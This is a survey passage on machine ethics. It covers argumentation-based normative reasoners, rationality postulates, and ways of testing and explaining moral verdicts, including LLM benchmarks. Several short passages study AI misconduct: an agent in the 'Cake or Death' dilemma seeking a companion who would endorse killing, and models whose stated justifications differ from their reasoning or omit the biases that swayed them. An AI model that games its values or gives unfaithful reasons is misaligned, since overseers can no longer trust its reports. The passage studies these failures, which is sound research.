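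The robot also ranks its duties without regard to probabilities. Dargasz ran 1,000 trials that each began with the conflict between the two duties, and gave the robot a 50% chance of pushing someone in when it collided with them. When a drowning person had a 10% chance of dying at each step, the robot succeeded in 761 rescues and pushed someone off the bridge 456 times. At 30%, it succeeded in only 413 rescues and pushed someone off 450 times. It ranked the duties the same way in both cases. Dargasz sees some merit in this, because small changes in the odds can't reverse the robot's priorities, but accepts that large changes perhaps should.

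The robot has the same difficulty with filters as Pac-Man. In one test, a person who never moved blocked the nearer of two bridges. A robot trained without the filter kept trying to cross there and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. When Dargasz switched the filter on during training, the robot learned to use the other bridge and delivered every package.

A robot can have the right reasons but learn the wrong way to follow them. The judge's rules forbade the robot to step onto the bridge while anybody was on it, but its network had learned only to avoid pushing people off. The judge therefore kept criticising the robot, even though its reason matched the judge's. More feedback would not have helped, because feedback changes only the robot's reasons and their ranking. A reward that Dargasz wrote by hand determines what counts as obeying those reasons.

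### From grids to larger worlds

The simulations are all tiny, and they come with labels for the relevant facts, such as whether someone is in the water. Baum and colleagues also assume that somebody has specified which moves in each state would begin a rescue and which would count as waiting.

Dargasz's largest map was a 9 × 9 grid with three bridges and four people. The reason-based robot still delivered every package and made 568 rescues in the 577 runs that required one. The calculation of the moral weight for the reward-based agent had not finished after two hours.

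The argumentation is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since Alcaraz computed the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks in an average of six milliseconds. Getting reliable facts into the graph is harder. The taxi agent gets them directly from its grid. Alcaraz suggests that a classifier or a language model could extract them from images or text, though this would take more computing.

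None of these experiments used a deployed system or an agent built on a language model. The normative supervisor checks every available action before each move, which is easy when Pac-Man has only a few directions to choose from. An agent that writes emails or code has no short list of actions to check. The supervisor would need software to sort what the agent might write into kinds of action that a norm could refer to, and it would let through any message that the software wrongly sorted as harmless.

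## Which formal criteria must such a system meet?

Even if the software sorts every message correctly and the norms are sensible, a program can combine the norms badly, for example by recommending two actions that nobody could carry out together. Logicians have proposed criteria that rule out such mistakes whatever the norms are about.

### A married bachelor

Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, proposed three "rationality postulates" for systems that combine defeasible rules with strict ones, which have no exceptions:

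- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- Closure: if the program accepts all the conditions of a strict rule, it also accepts the rule's conclusion.
- Indirect consistency: the accepted conclusions still contain no contradiction after we add everything that follows from them by the strict rules.

Every extension has to meet all three, and so does the set of conclusions that the extensions share.

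In one example, John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He also often stays out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under two strict rules, a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not.

The argument that John has a wife and the argument that he doesn't attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. But no rule leads to "not married" or "not a bachelor", so nothing attacks the arguments that he is married and that he is a bachelor, and the grounded extension contains both. The output meets direct consistency because neither statement is the negation of the other. It fails closure because it includes "John is married" but not "John has a wife". It also fails indirect consistency because applying the strict rules to it yields both that he has a wife and that he doesn't.

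The same thing can happen with duties. Suppose a promise supports going to the café, an accident supports staying at the roadside, and the only strict rules are that the café is in town and the roadside isn't. The program then accepts both duties and leaves open only whether you should be in town.

Caminada and Amgoud add the contrapositive of each strict rule: if John has a wife, he is not a bachelor, and if he has no wife, he is not married. The ring now supports an argument that he isn't a bachelor, and the late nights support one that he isn't married. The grounded extension contains only the ring and the late nights, so the program draws no conclusion about whether he is married.

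Contrapositives alone don't repair preferred extensions. The argument that John is a bachelor can attack the argument that he isn't, and the argument that he is married can defend itself in the same way, so a set that contains both the bachelor and the marriage arguments is still admissible. Caminada and Amgoud therefore let one argument contradict another only at a conclusion drawn by a defeasible rule. "He is not a bachelor" follows strictly from "he has a wife", so a counterargument has to attack the defeasible step from the ring to the marriage. This leaves two preferred extensions, one in which John is married, has a wife and isn't a bachelor, and one in which he is a bachelor, has no wife and isn't married.

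A strict rule with several conditions needs a contrapositive for each condition. For example, "if p and q, then r" needs "if p and not r, then not q" and "if q and not r, then not p". This adds few rules. Adding every rule that follows in classical logic would be a mistake, because one of them is "if p and not p, then not q". An argument for p and an argument for not p could then combine to attack an unrelated argument for q.

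Some conflicts involve three statements, any two of which are compatible, such as "the smart speaker ought to call an ambulance", "it ought to call the police" and "it can make only one call". Caminada and Amgoud use an example of this form to criticize an earlier system by Prakken and Sartor, which accepts all three statements because it checks for conflicts between only two arguments at a time.

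Liao and colleagues prove that the Jiminy advisor meets the postulates, leaving permissions aside, but the result is weaker than it seems. The advisor has no strict rules, so closure and indirect consistency hold trivially. Its list of conflicts also contains only pairs of statements. The designer could list the two calls as conflicting, but the advisor would then treat them that way even when the speaker could make both.

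In *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, Prakken uses the lottery paradox to argue that a system should not always have to meet the postulates. If a lottery has 1,000 tickets and one of them will win, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but not that they will all lose. He proposes a system that keeps direct consistency but only restricted forms of the other two postulates.

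This seems right for beliefs. A hospital that vaccinates 10,000 people can expect each person to be fine and still keep a treatment for bad reactions in stock. It is harder to defend for duties, because a set of duties that can't all be fulfilled is of little use to a machine that has to act.

### Conflicts that a preference hides

A value-based framework drops an attack if the target's value ranks above the attacker's. Amgoud and Vesic, in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, show how this can produce a contradiction. Suppose you want to buy a violin, and an expert tells you that Stradivari made it, so it is expensive. Your three-year-old son says that Stradivari didn't make it. His argument attacks the expert's, but the expert's doesn't attack his, because its conclusion is about the price. You rank experts above children, so your son's attack fails. You therefore accept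 both arguments and conclude both that Stradivari made the violin and that he didn't.

A traveller can accept both that the train to Paris is pleasant and that the flight is quick, even if one argument attacks the other, because both reasons can be true. Bench-Capon could cite such cases to reply that accepting an argument together with its attacker is often harmless. But a graph that shows only arguments and attacks doesn't distinguish an outweighed reason from a false statement.

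Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare four ways of handling an attack on a higher-ranked argument. Applied to the original insulin case, they give different verdicts. (A says that Hal is justified, B that it is wrong to infringe property rights, C that he infringes none if he pays, and D that he may take the insulin even if he can't pay.)

| What happens to the attack | Life first | Property first |
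|---|---|---|
| drop it | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
| reverse it | {A, D} | {A, C} |
| keep it, unless the target attacks back | {B, D} | {B, D} |
| keep it and add the reverse attack | {A, D} or {B, D} | {A, C} or {B, D} |

Only dropping the attack lets an audience accept two arguments when one attacks the other.

Reversing the attack gives each audience one answer, but it changes what the audiences agree on. In Bench-Capon's version, every audience accepts D because nothing attacks it. With reversal, D's failed attack on C becomes an attack by C on D, so audiences that put property first reject D. In the ring of L, M and N, these audiences now accept only N, whereas every audience accepts L in Bench-Capon's version.

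Keeping one-way attacks makes the values irrelevant in Hal's case, where every attack is one-way. But it helps a machine that learns its user's preferences one at a time. Kaci and colleagues report that, with grounded extensions, a new preference never forces such a machine to withdraw a conclusion.

*ABA+* (Čyras and Toni, 2016) builds reversal into assumption-based argumentation, and the Jiminy advisor also uses it. Kaci and colleagues object to reversal with an example. A parent won't let a child watch television on a weekday evening because of classes, and the child replies that the school has cancelled them. If the parent's argument ranks higher, reversal lets it defeat the news of the cancellation.

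The ranking seems to be at fault here, since a parent's authority has no bearing on whether the school is open. The Jiminy advisor avoids the problem for plain facts by ranking them above duties. But its rules can rank one stakeholder's classifications above another's, so the parent might still win an argument about what counts as a school night.

Another repair is to record conflicts in both directions from the start. The expert's argument about the price contains a smaller argument that Stradivari made the violin, based on the expert's word. This smaller argument contradicts the boy's, so the two should attack each other. Your ranking then removes the boy's attack and leaves the expert's. In the ranked-norm systems of Liao and colleagues, arguments with opposite conclusions always attack each other, so when they differ in rank, exactly one defeats the other.

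One can also forbid any extension that contains an argument and its attacker, even if the attack fails, but this isn't enough by itself. With only the boy's failed attack in the graph, neither argument defeats the other, so each forms an extension alone and you might end up believing the boy. Amgoud and Vesic therefore use the ranking a second time, to compare whole sets of compatible arguments, which leaves only the expert's argument. Their paper *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks* treats repairing the attacks and refining the evaluation as separate roles for preferences.

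### Wishes, violations, exceptions and ties

A duty can hold even if nobody fulfils it, so systems of norms need some criteria of their own.

One criterion is that the system must not allow wishful thinking, which means concluding that something is true because it ought to be. A designer can test for this by deleting all the duties and checking that the factual conclusions stay the same. The Jiminy advisor passes this test because no duty can defeat a fact or a classification.

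A second criterion is that when someone violates a duty, as Jones does if he doesn't help his neighbours, the program should still work out what he ought to do next without contradicting itself. The Jiminy advisor does this by filtering out any duty that a known fact contradicts. Liao and colleagues say that such a duty keeps its force but can't guide immediate action.

Although the output doesn't mention the violation, a designer could detect it by running the program again without the fact. If the duty returns, somebody has violated it. But if a therapist has reported a dangerous client, the duty of confidentiality doesn't return, because the exception for threats still defeats it.

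Liao and colleagues also prove a result about exceptions, that no extension contains both a permission and a contrary duty. But the advisor's recommendation can draw on several extensions. Suppose one stakeholder's norms classify the client's outburst as a threat and another's don't. The therapist may then report the outburst in one extension, while the duty of confidentiality stands in the other. Because no two duties conflict, there is no moral dilemma, and the advisor recommends every duty that appears in at least one extension, which means the therapist should keep quiet.

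A disputed exception therefore does not apply. This may be a sensible default for confidentiality, but it lets any stakeholder block another's exception by disputing the classification behind it.

Finally, a program shouldn't choose arbitrarily between equals. Preferred and grounded extensions both meet this criterion, since they treat equal arguments, such as Ross's two, the same way. But a program that returns the first preferred extension it finds may fail. The order in which someone entered the norms can then decide who gets help, and this is less openly arbitrary than tossing a coin.

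### What the Jiminy advisor gives up

Liao and colleagues exclude two kinds of inference from the advisor to keep it simple and fast.

The advisor can't reason by cases. Suppose radios are forbidden in the park and in the classroom, and you know you are in one or the other. You can conclude that you shouldn't turn on your radio, but the advisor can't, because neither norm's condition is a known fact. The same gap could matter more in a building where an alarm means either fire or a gas leak. If both require evacuation but the sensor can't distinguish them, the advisor recommends nothing unless the designer adds a norm for the alarm itself.

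The advisor also can't derive one duty from another. If a care robot ought to bring its owner's medication whenever it drives him to dialysis, the advisor can derive the duty to bring the medication from the fact that the robot drives him, but not from a duty to drive him.

The designer could instead write that the robot ought to bring the medication whenever there is an appointment. But if a snowstorm overrides the duty to drive, the robot still has a duty to bring medication on a journey it shouldn't make. The designer would then have to add another exception, which wouldn't be needed if the duty to bring the medication were derived from the duty to drive.

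### Deciding quickly

A VAF without cycles of arguments that share a value has only one preferred extension for a given audience. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that this extension can be found in polynomial time, so evaluation remains manageable as the framework grows.

It is much harder to find out whether at least one audience would accept an argument, or whether all of them would. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that the first problem, subjective acceptance, is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed ranking makes the argument acceptable, but no known method finds such a ranking quickly in every case. The second problem, objective acceptance, is coNP-complete. A single ranking under which the argument fails refutes objective acceptance, but confirming it requires ruling out every such ranking.

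Ten values have 10! = 3,628,800 strict orderings. A program that checks a million orderings per second would need about four seconds to try them all, which is too slow for a car. With 20 values it would need about 77,000 years. These are worst cases, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon cite work by Dunne that identifies a large class of frameworks for which both questions are tractable. Some algorithms also avoid listing every extension.

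A machine that must act quickly should therefore start with a fixed ranking. Its designers can investigate beforehand which verdicts depend on that ranking. The machine may still be slow if several arguments for the same value attack one another in a cycle. A VAF with only one value is an ordinary Dung framework, and deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension of a Dung framework is also hard in the worst case.

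The grounded extension avoids this difficulty, but Liao and colleagues warn that it easily leads to empty recommendations. Stable extensions give solid justifications, but a framework may have no stable extension, in which case the advisor has nothing to send.

Liao and colleagues also let a machine that is short of time limit the advisor's search for dilemmas to certain decisions, such as those covered by the most pressing norms. As defined, however, the advisor's recommendation still includes the duties from every extension, even duties about matters it didn't check. Although each extension is consistent, the combined advice could therefore include duties both to save a recording and to delete it.

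### Checking norms by machine

A designer would like to find such problems before the machine is used. For a small system, a program can try every situation. The smart speaker example has ten propositions, and each can be known to be true, known to be false, or unknown, which gives at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sets of facts. With 40 propositions the maximum is about 12 billion billion, so the designer needs a general proof.

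LogiKEy, a method Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre presented in 2020, uses software for checking mathematical proofs. The designer first defines a logic of duties in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, then writes the norms in that logic, and finally describes particular situations. Automatic provers search for proofs of statements the designer chooses, including the statement that the norms contradict each other. A separate tool searches for a small model in which all the norms hold, and finding one shows that the norms are consistent.

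One of their examples comes from data protection. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. If it does, it ought to keep the data, and if it doesn't, it ought to erase them. It has processed some data unlawfully. These statements have the same structure as Chisholm's story about Jones, and they lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. The designer can then switch to a logic made for contrary-to-duty norms, without rewriting the law, and check again.

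The method can prove that a problem never arises, which testing a few situations can't do. But higher-order logic, the language of Isabelle/HOL, is so expressive that no procedure can answer every question in it. If the search runs out of time, the designer still doesn't know whether the problem can arise. The software also checks only the formulas, so it may find the norms consistent even if somebody left out an exception when translating the law.

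### Consistent and wrong

A machine with no norms meets nearly all of these criteria, yet it would leave an injured person at the roadside. It meets them because it has no duties that could conflict, never mistakes a wish for a fact, and decides instantly.

Adding norms doesn't remove the difficulty. Greedy, Reduction and Optimization each gave the doctor a consistent set of duties, but these sets can't all be correct. A hospital could also adopt the single norm that staff ought to turn away anyone who can't pay. A proof assistant would confirm that this norm is consistent, but a machine that followed it would always turn away a poor man in a diabetic coma.

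## How can its moral verdicts be tested and explained?

A hospital's norms can be consistent and still allow it to turn away a dying man, so testers must also compare a machine's verdicts with a standard of good conduct. Researchers have tried using the opinions of ethicists or the public, collections of dilemmas, and norms supplied by stakeholders as that standard.

### Agreement with ethicists

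The Andersons, whose eldercare robot learned its principle from ethicists' verdicts, proposed an "ethical Turing test". Alan Turing had suggested comparing a machine's answers with a person's, which avoids defining intelligence. In the Andersons' version, ethicists and the machine choose the preferable action in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its answers match the ethicists' answers.

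In *GenEth* (2018), the Andersons report that five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions and chose the system's answer 123 times out of 140 (88%). One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112 (85%). Some of the questions also came from the training cases, where agreement shows only that the principle fits the data it was learned from.

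It is hard to say whether 85% is good without knowing how often ethicists agree with one another. The test also finds only the mistakes that its questions cover. Clause 7 of the robot's principle sets no limit on the loss of autonomy, but no ethicist would notice this unless a question involved a large loss of autonomy in exchange for a small reduction in harm.

### Agreement with the public

Asking the public gives a larger and less specialised sample. In the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, people chose between two outcomes in each of a series of scenarios.

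But people's answers can depend on their role. In their paper on the Jiminy advisor, Liao and colleagues point out that pedestrians would like a car to hit a wall and kill its one passenger if this saves several pedestrians, but the same people would rather not buy such a car. A car that protected its passenger would therefore match the public's answers as buyers but not as pedestrians. Liao and colleagues also reject majority rule as a way for a machine to decide, yet scoring a machine by its agreement with the public uses majority rule to judge its decisions.

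The choice of statistic also matters, because correlation doesn't measure whether ratings match. If people rate the wrongness of five acts as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is perfect but the machine and the people disagree on every act. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Grizzard and colleagues that found only weak agreement between ChatGPT and human moral judgements on measures other than correlation.

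### Collections of dilemmas

Bjørgen and colleagues argued in *Cake, Death, and Trolleys* (2018) that some ethical dilemmas can serve as benchmarks and proposed an open collection of them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) calls simulated dilemmas the most popular way to evaluate ethical machines.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes a standard dilemma called "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can bake, kill, or ask a companion which is right. The agent earns 1 for baking if baking is right, and 3 for killing if killing is right.

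Suppose the agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and the wrong act is worth nothing. Baking at once is worth 0.5 on average, and killing at once is worth 1.5. Asking first is worth (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2, so the agent asks. If the companion is out, the agent kills three people, because killing is worth more on average than baking.

An agent can therefore pass this test without objecting to murder. The test checks whether the agent asks about the "true" utility function before it acts, and assumes that such a function exists. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* also warns that an agent could manipulate its own values to avoid a hard choice. Here the agent gets more utility if killing turns out to be right, so it has a reason to look for a companion who will say that it is.

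The trolley problem has a different weakness as a test, because machines can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A utilitarian would divert it because five deaths are worse than one. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) considers a machine that reasons on behalf of the railway company, for which diverting the train is best because five deaths make a worse headline. If the expected answer is "divert", a test that checks only the verdict would pass both.

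*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) objects that philosophers never meant such cases to have a set of correct answers. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a paper about abortion, and it was useful partly because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys than about abortion. Dilemmas of this kind bring out disagreements between theories and intuitions, so they are an odd choice for testing whether a machine's verdicts are correct.

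Tests can reveal inconsistency even when no one knows the right answer. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) tested Delphi, an early language model trained to make moral judgements. Its answers to a questionnaire showed a strong aversion to using harm as a means, and a preference for allowing harm over causing it. The researchers therefore predicted that it would not divert the trolley in the trolley problem, but it answered that diverting it was ok.

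### What can be scored when values differ

A value-based framework makes an answer key even harder to write. In the insulin case, people who put life first conclude that Hal owes Carla nothing, while people who put property first conclude that he must pay. A tester who uses "Hal must pay" as the correct answer marks the first group wrong for having different values.

Once the tester fixes the arguments, the attacks and the audience, the program's rules usually determine the correct verdict. In Hal's case, reversing the audience's ranking of values should change the verdict about compensation but not the verdict that he was justified. A program that fails either check has misapplied its own rules, regardless of the tester's moral view of the case.

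*MoralityGym* (2026) applies a similar approach to agents that make a series of decisions. It pairs dilemmas with ranked norms. One example ranking, for the trolley problem where you could push a man off a bridge, places avoiding personal force above saving many people. A tester can check whether an agent respects that ranking without claiming that everyone should.

For the Jiminy advisor, the equivalent test is whether it applies the stakeholders' norms faithfully. A tester could show each stakeholder some situations and ask whether the advisor had applied that stakeholder's norms as intended. This would catch an exception that someone left out when formalising a rule. The tester would have to ask whether the norm was applied correctly rather than whether the stakeholder liked the outcome, since a norm can apply and still be overridden by another. The test would not assess the norms themselves,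 so a machine could get a perfect score for correctly applying a hospital's norm of turning away anyone who can't pay.

### Reading an explanation off the graph

People affected by a decision may care more about the reason for it than about its score. Liao and colleagues require Jiminy to explain its decisions because the stakeholders may not know one another's norms. They draw on the computer scientist Tim Miller, who reviewed how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they expect one or two causes rather than a full list.

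Suppose the smart speaker has reported a threat, and its owner asks why it didn't protect her privacy instead. The program can trace the answer through the graph:

1. The duty to report comes from one of the owner's own norms, that a device should report information about a grave danger to society, and from the fact that the data revealed such a danger.
2. The duty to protect her privacy attacks the duty to report.
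3. The duty to comply with the law defeats the duty to protect her privacy.
4. Those two duties would normally defeat each other, but one of the advisor's own rules puts the law above the user when there is a threat.

The owner can now dispute specific points. She might say that the speaker misheard, that she never meant her norm to cover this, or that nobody consulted her about the rule in step 4. She might also ask whoever wrote the list of conflicts why complying with the law should conflict with privacy at all.

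The same method explains why a machine rejected an option. In the eldercare example, the patient has refused his medication, and the robot warns him instead of charging its battery. Liao and the Andersons trace this choice to an argument built from clause 7 and the consequences of warning. That argument attacks the case for charging, and nothing defeats it.

The English version says that a one-point reduction in harm, even with some loss of autonomy, is preferable to one point of readiness. It omits that charging scores −1 for minimising harm, so the two actions differ by two points on that duty. The patient would hear this version rather than see the graph, which contains the right numbers.

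The explanation for the warning itself is less detailed. The robot accepts it because no argument attacks it, which means only that no clause favours another action over warning. Liao and the Andersons leave it to future work to connect each clause with the ethicists' cases behind it.

They prove that the graph accepts exactly the actions the robot's procedure could choose, so the explanation matches the choice. The proof assumes that no action further down the robot's list beats the top one outright. That assumption fails when the principle ranks scores in a circle. A sorting program would still put some action first, and the robot would carry it out with no accepted argument to explain it.

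### What each kind of agent can say for itself

Explanations matter most after something has gone wrong. The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that studying excuses could help us understand ethics, and Bench-Capon asks what excuses could be made for machines built to his three designs.

A rule-following agent can defend an action on the grounds that it obeyed the rules. Bench-Capon compares this to the defence given by companies that legally avoid tax, a defence the public tends to dislike. The same defence is worse when a driver hits a pedestrian because swerving would have meant crossing to the wrong side of the road. If the designer enforced the rules by deleting forbidden actions, the agent can't give even this defence, because it has no record of the rules.

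A utility maximiser can show its model of the situation, its utility function and its search procedure. People can check the model for careless omissions and the utility function for bad values. Bench-Capon expects the most interesting disputes to be about the search, which has to ignore some of what other people might do. His example is a chess program that accepts a draw when its team needs a win. The program can defend the draw on the grounds that it assumed perfect play from its opponent, but this is a poor defence if the opponent was weak or short of time.

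A value-based reasoner can list the arguments it accepted and rejected, and the preferences that decided between them. For example, a game-playing program may be able to take a draw when its team needs a win. The team's need is an argument against the draw. Someone could reply that playing on loses against perfect play, but perfect play is never certain. Bench-Capon concludes that the program would take the draw only if it ranked its own record above the team's result, a preference anyone can recognise as selfish.

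This is persuasive if somebody has told the program about the team. Otherwise its excuse is the same as the utility maximiser's, that it considered only its own game. A program that knew about the team but wrongly judged its opponent too strong to slip up would also have been mistaken rather than selfish. Bench-Capon is probably right that people find excuses that mention values easier to assess, since their own excuses use the same terms, but he doesn't test this.

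### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Liao and the Andersons also expect arguments to work better than logical proofs, which they think will always be opaque to some people. They haven't tested their explanations on patients or nurses, but they cite a 1995 study by Ye and Johnson of expert systems, which are programs that give specialist advice. Justifications changed users' attitudes towards the system more than the other types of explanation studied.

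A change of attitude is a worrying measure of an explanation's success, because an explanation that makes a nurse trust the robot does harm if the robot is wrong. It would be more informative to show her the explanation and ask her to predict what the robot will do if the patient refuses again, or to insert a wrong score and see whether she finds it.

### Language models that argue without a framework

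Language models now write fluent moral arguments without a graph or a list of values. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether these arguments withstand questioning. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas that had no clearly preferred answer and let each model reach any verdict.

A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then identified the type of argument the model had used and posed the critical questions for that type. The questions come from Douglas Walton's work, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon also used for their list of objections. The model answered, and two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored its defence on whether its claims were reasonable, relevant, and sufficient grounds for the conclusion. A defence failed if it got the lowest score on any criterion.

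The researchers did this separately for the reasoning each model produced before its verdict and the justification it gave afterwards. GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, so they could score only its justifications.

| Model | Defences that failed | Same type of argument before and after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | not available |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 78.5% |
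| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

The judges agreed on whether the defence failed in 89.6% of 3,389 cases, and people decided the rest. Claude judged its own answers, but GPT-5.4 judged them about as strictly.

Most of the failures came from hedging. Defences with weak grounds used about 1.3 modal verbs such as "might" per 100 words, compared with 0.9 in the others. Models rarely contradicted or abandoned their original argument outright (2.1% of scores). Henselmans and colleagues admit that their scoring can't distinguish evasion from a sensible concession. We would want a robot to qualify its view if a patient told it something it hadn't considered, so a model that fails half the time on this test isn't necessarily a worse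 adviser than one that hardly ever fails.

Zhu and Lazar examine a different test, MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. Philosophers wrote a checklist for each of 1,000 dilemmas, with criteria for a good moral analysis, and leading models' answers scored only about 60–75%. Zhu and Lazar suspected that the test was partly to blame. They asked models to do what the philosophers had done, and write a checklist for each of 100 dilemmas. Then they measured how much of the philosophers' checklist each one covered:

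| Model | Coverage by the model's own checklist | Score for its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria were tied to one line of argument, contrary to MoReBench's instruction. GPT-5.4 proposed more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

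This is good evidence that models can list most of the considerations a philosopher would, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Unlike a ranking of values, a checklist can include both autonomy and harm without specifying which should prevail. The small models' results are also suspicious. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Either a very small model reasons about morality almost as well as a large one, or the test has become too easy to show the difference between them.

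Zhu and Lazar accept that the checklists can't establish whether a recommendation fits the argument for it. They also note that no human has taken the test the models took, so nobody knows what a philosopher would score.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model can defend an argument well even if the argument played no part in its verdict. Henselmans and colleagues compared the argument models gave before each verdict with the one they gave after it, and found that the two were of different types in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications. Someone who read only the justifications would think consequences mattered more to the verdicts than the reasoning suggests.

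Some of these differences may be noise. A single judge had to label each text with its most prominent type of argument, so a small change of emphasis could change the label. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers had only the provider's summary of the reasoning. Even when the two texts match, neither proves what produced the verdict.

Experiments that change part of the input and observe the effect on the verdict are more informative. Henselmans and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that biases placed in models' instructions could sway the models without being mentioned in the reasons they gave. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. If an irrelevant detail changes a verdict and the justification omits it, the justification is at best incomplete.

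### What a graph guarantees and what it leaves out

When a program computes its decision from an argument graph, anyone with the same graph, priorities and rule of acceptance can repeat the calculation and get the same result. No argument outside the graph can have affected that result. We can also test the explanation by changing the graph. If we delete the rule that puts the law above the user when there is a threat, the smart speaker again faces a dilemma between reporting the threat and protecting its owner's privacy. By contrast, deleting a sentence from a language model's rationale may leave the model's verdict unchanged.

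The guarantee covers only the step from the graph to the verdict, not the accuracy of the microphone input, the quality of the norms, or the translation into English. In Dargasz's bridge robot, the reasons rule out some actions and neural networks choose among the rest, so the reasons can't fully explain which way the robot walked. If a language model produces a verdict first and a graph afterwards, the graph is just another after-the-fact rationale.

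A graph also covers only what somebody has put into it. Zhu and Lazar counted the criteria that appeared only among the models' or only among the philosophers', and found 47 about humiliation or shame from the models and four from the philosophers. The eldercare robot has seven duties, and none concerns humiliation. A language model might point out that an old man could feel humiliated when a machine threatens to report him for not taking his tablets. The robot can't take this into account until the ethicists add a duty for it.
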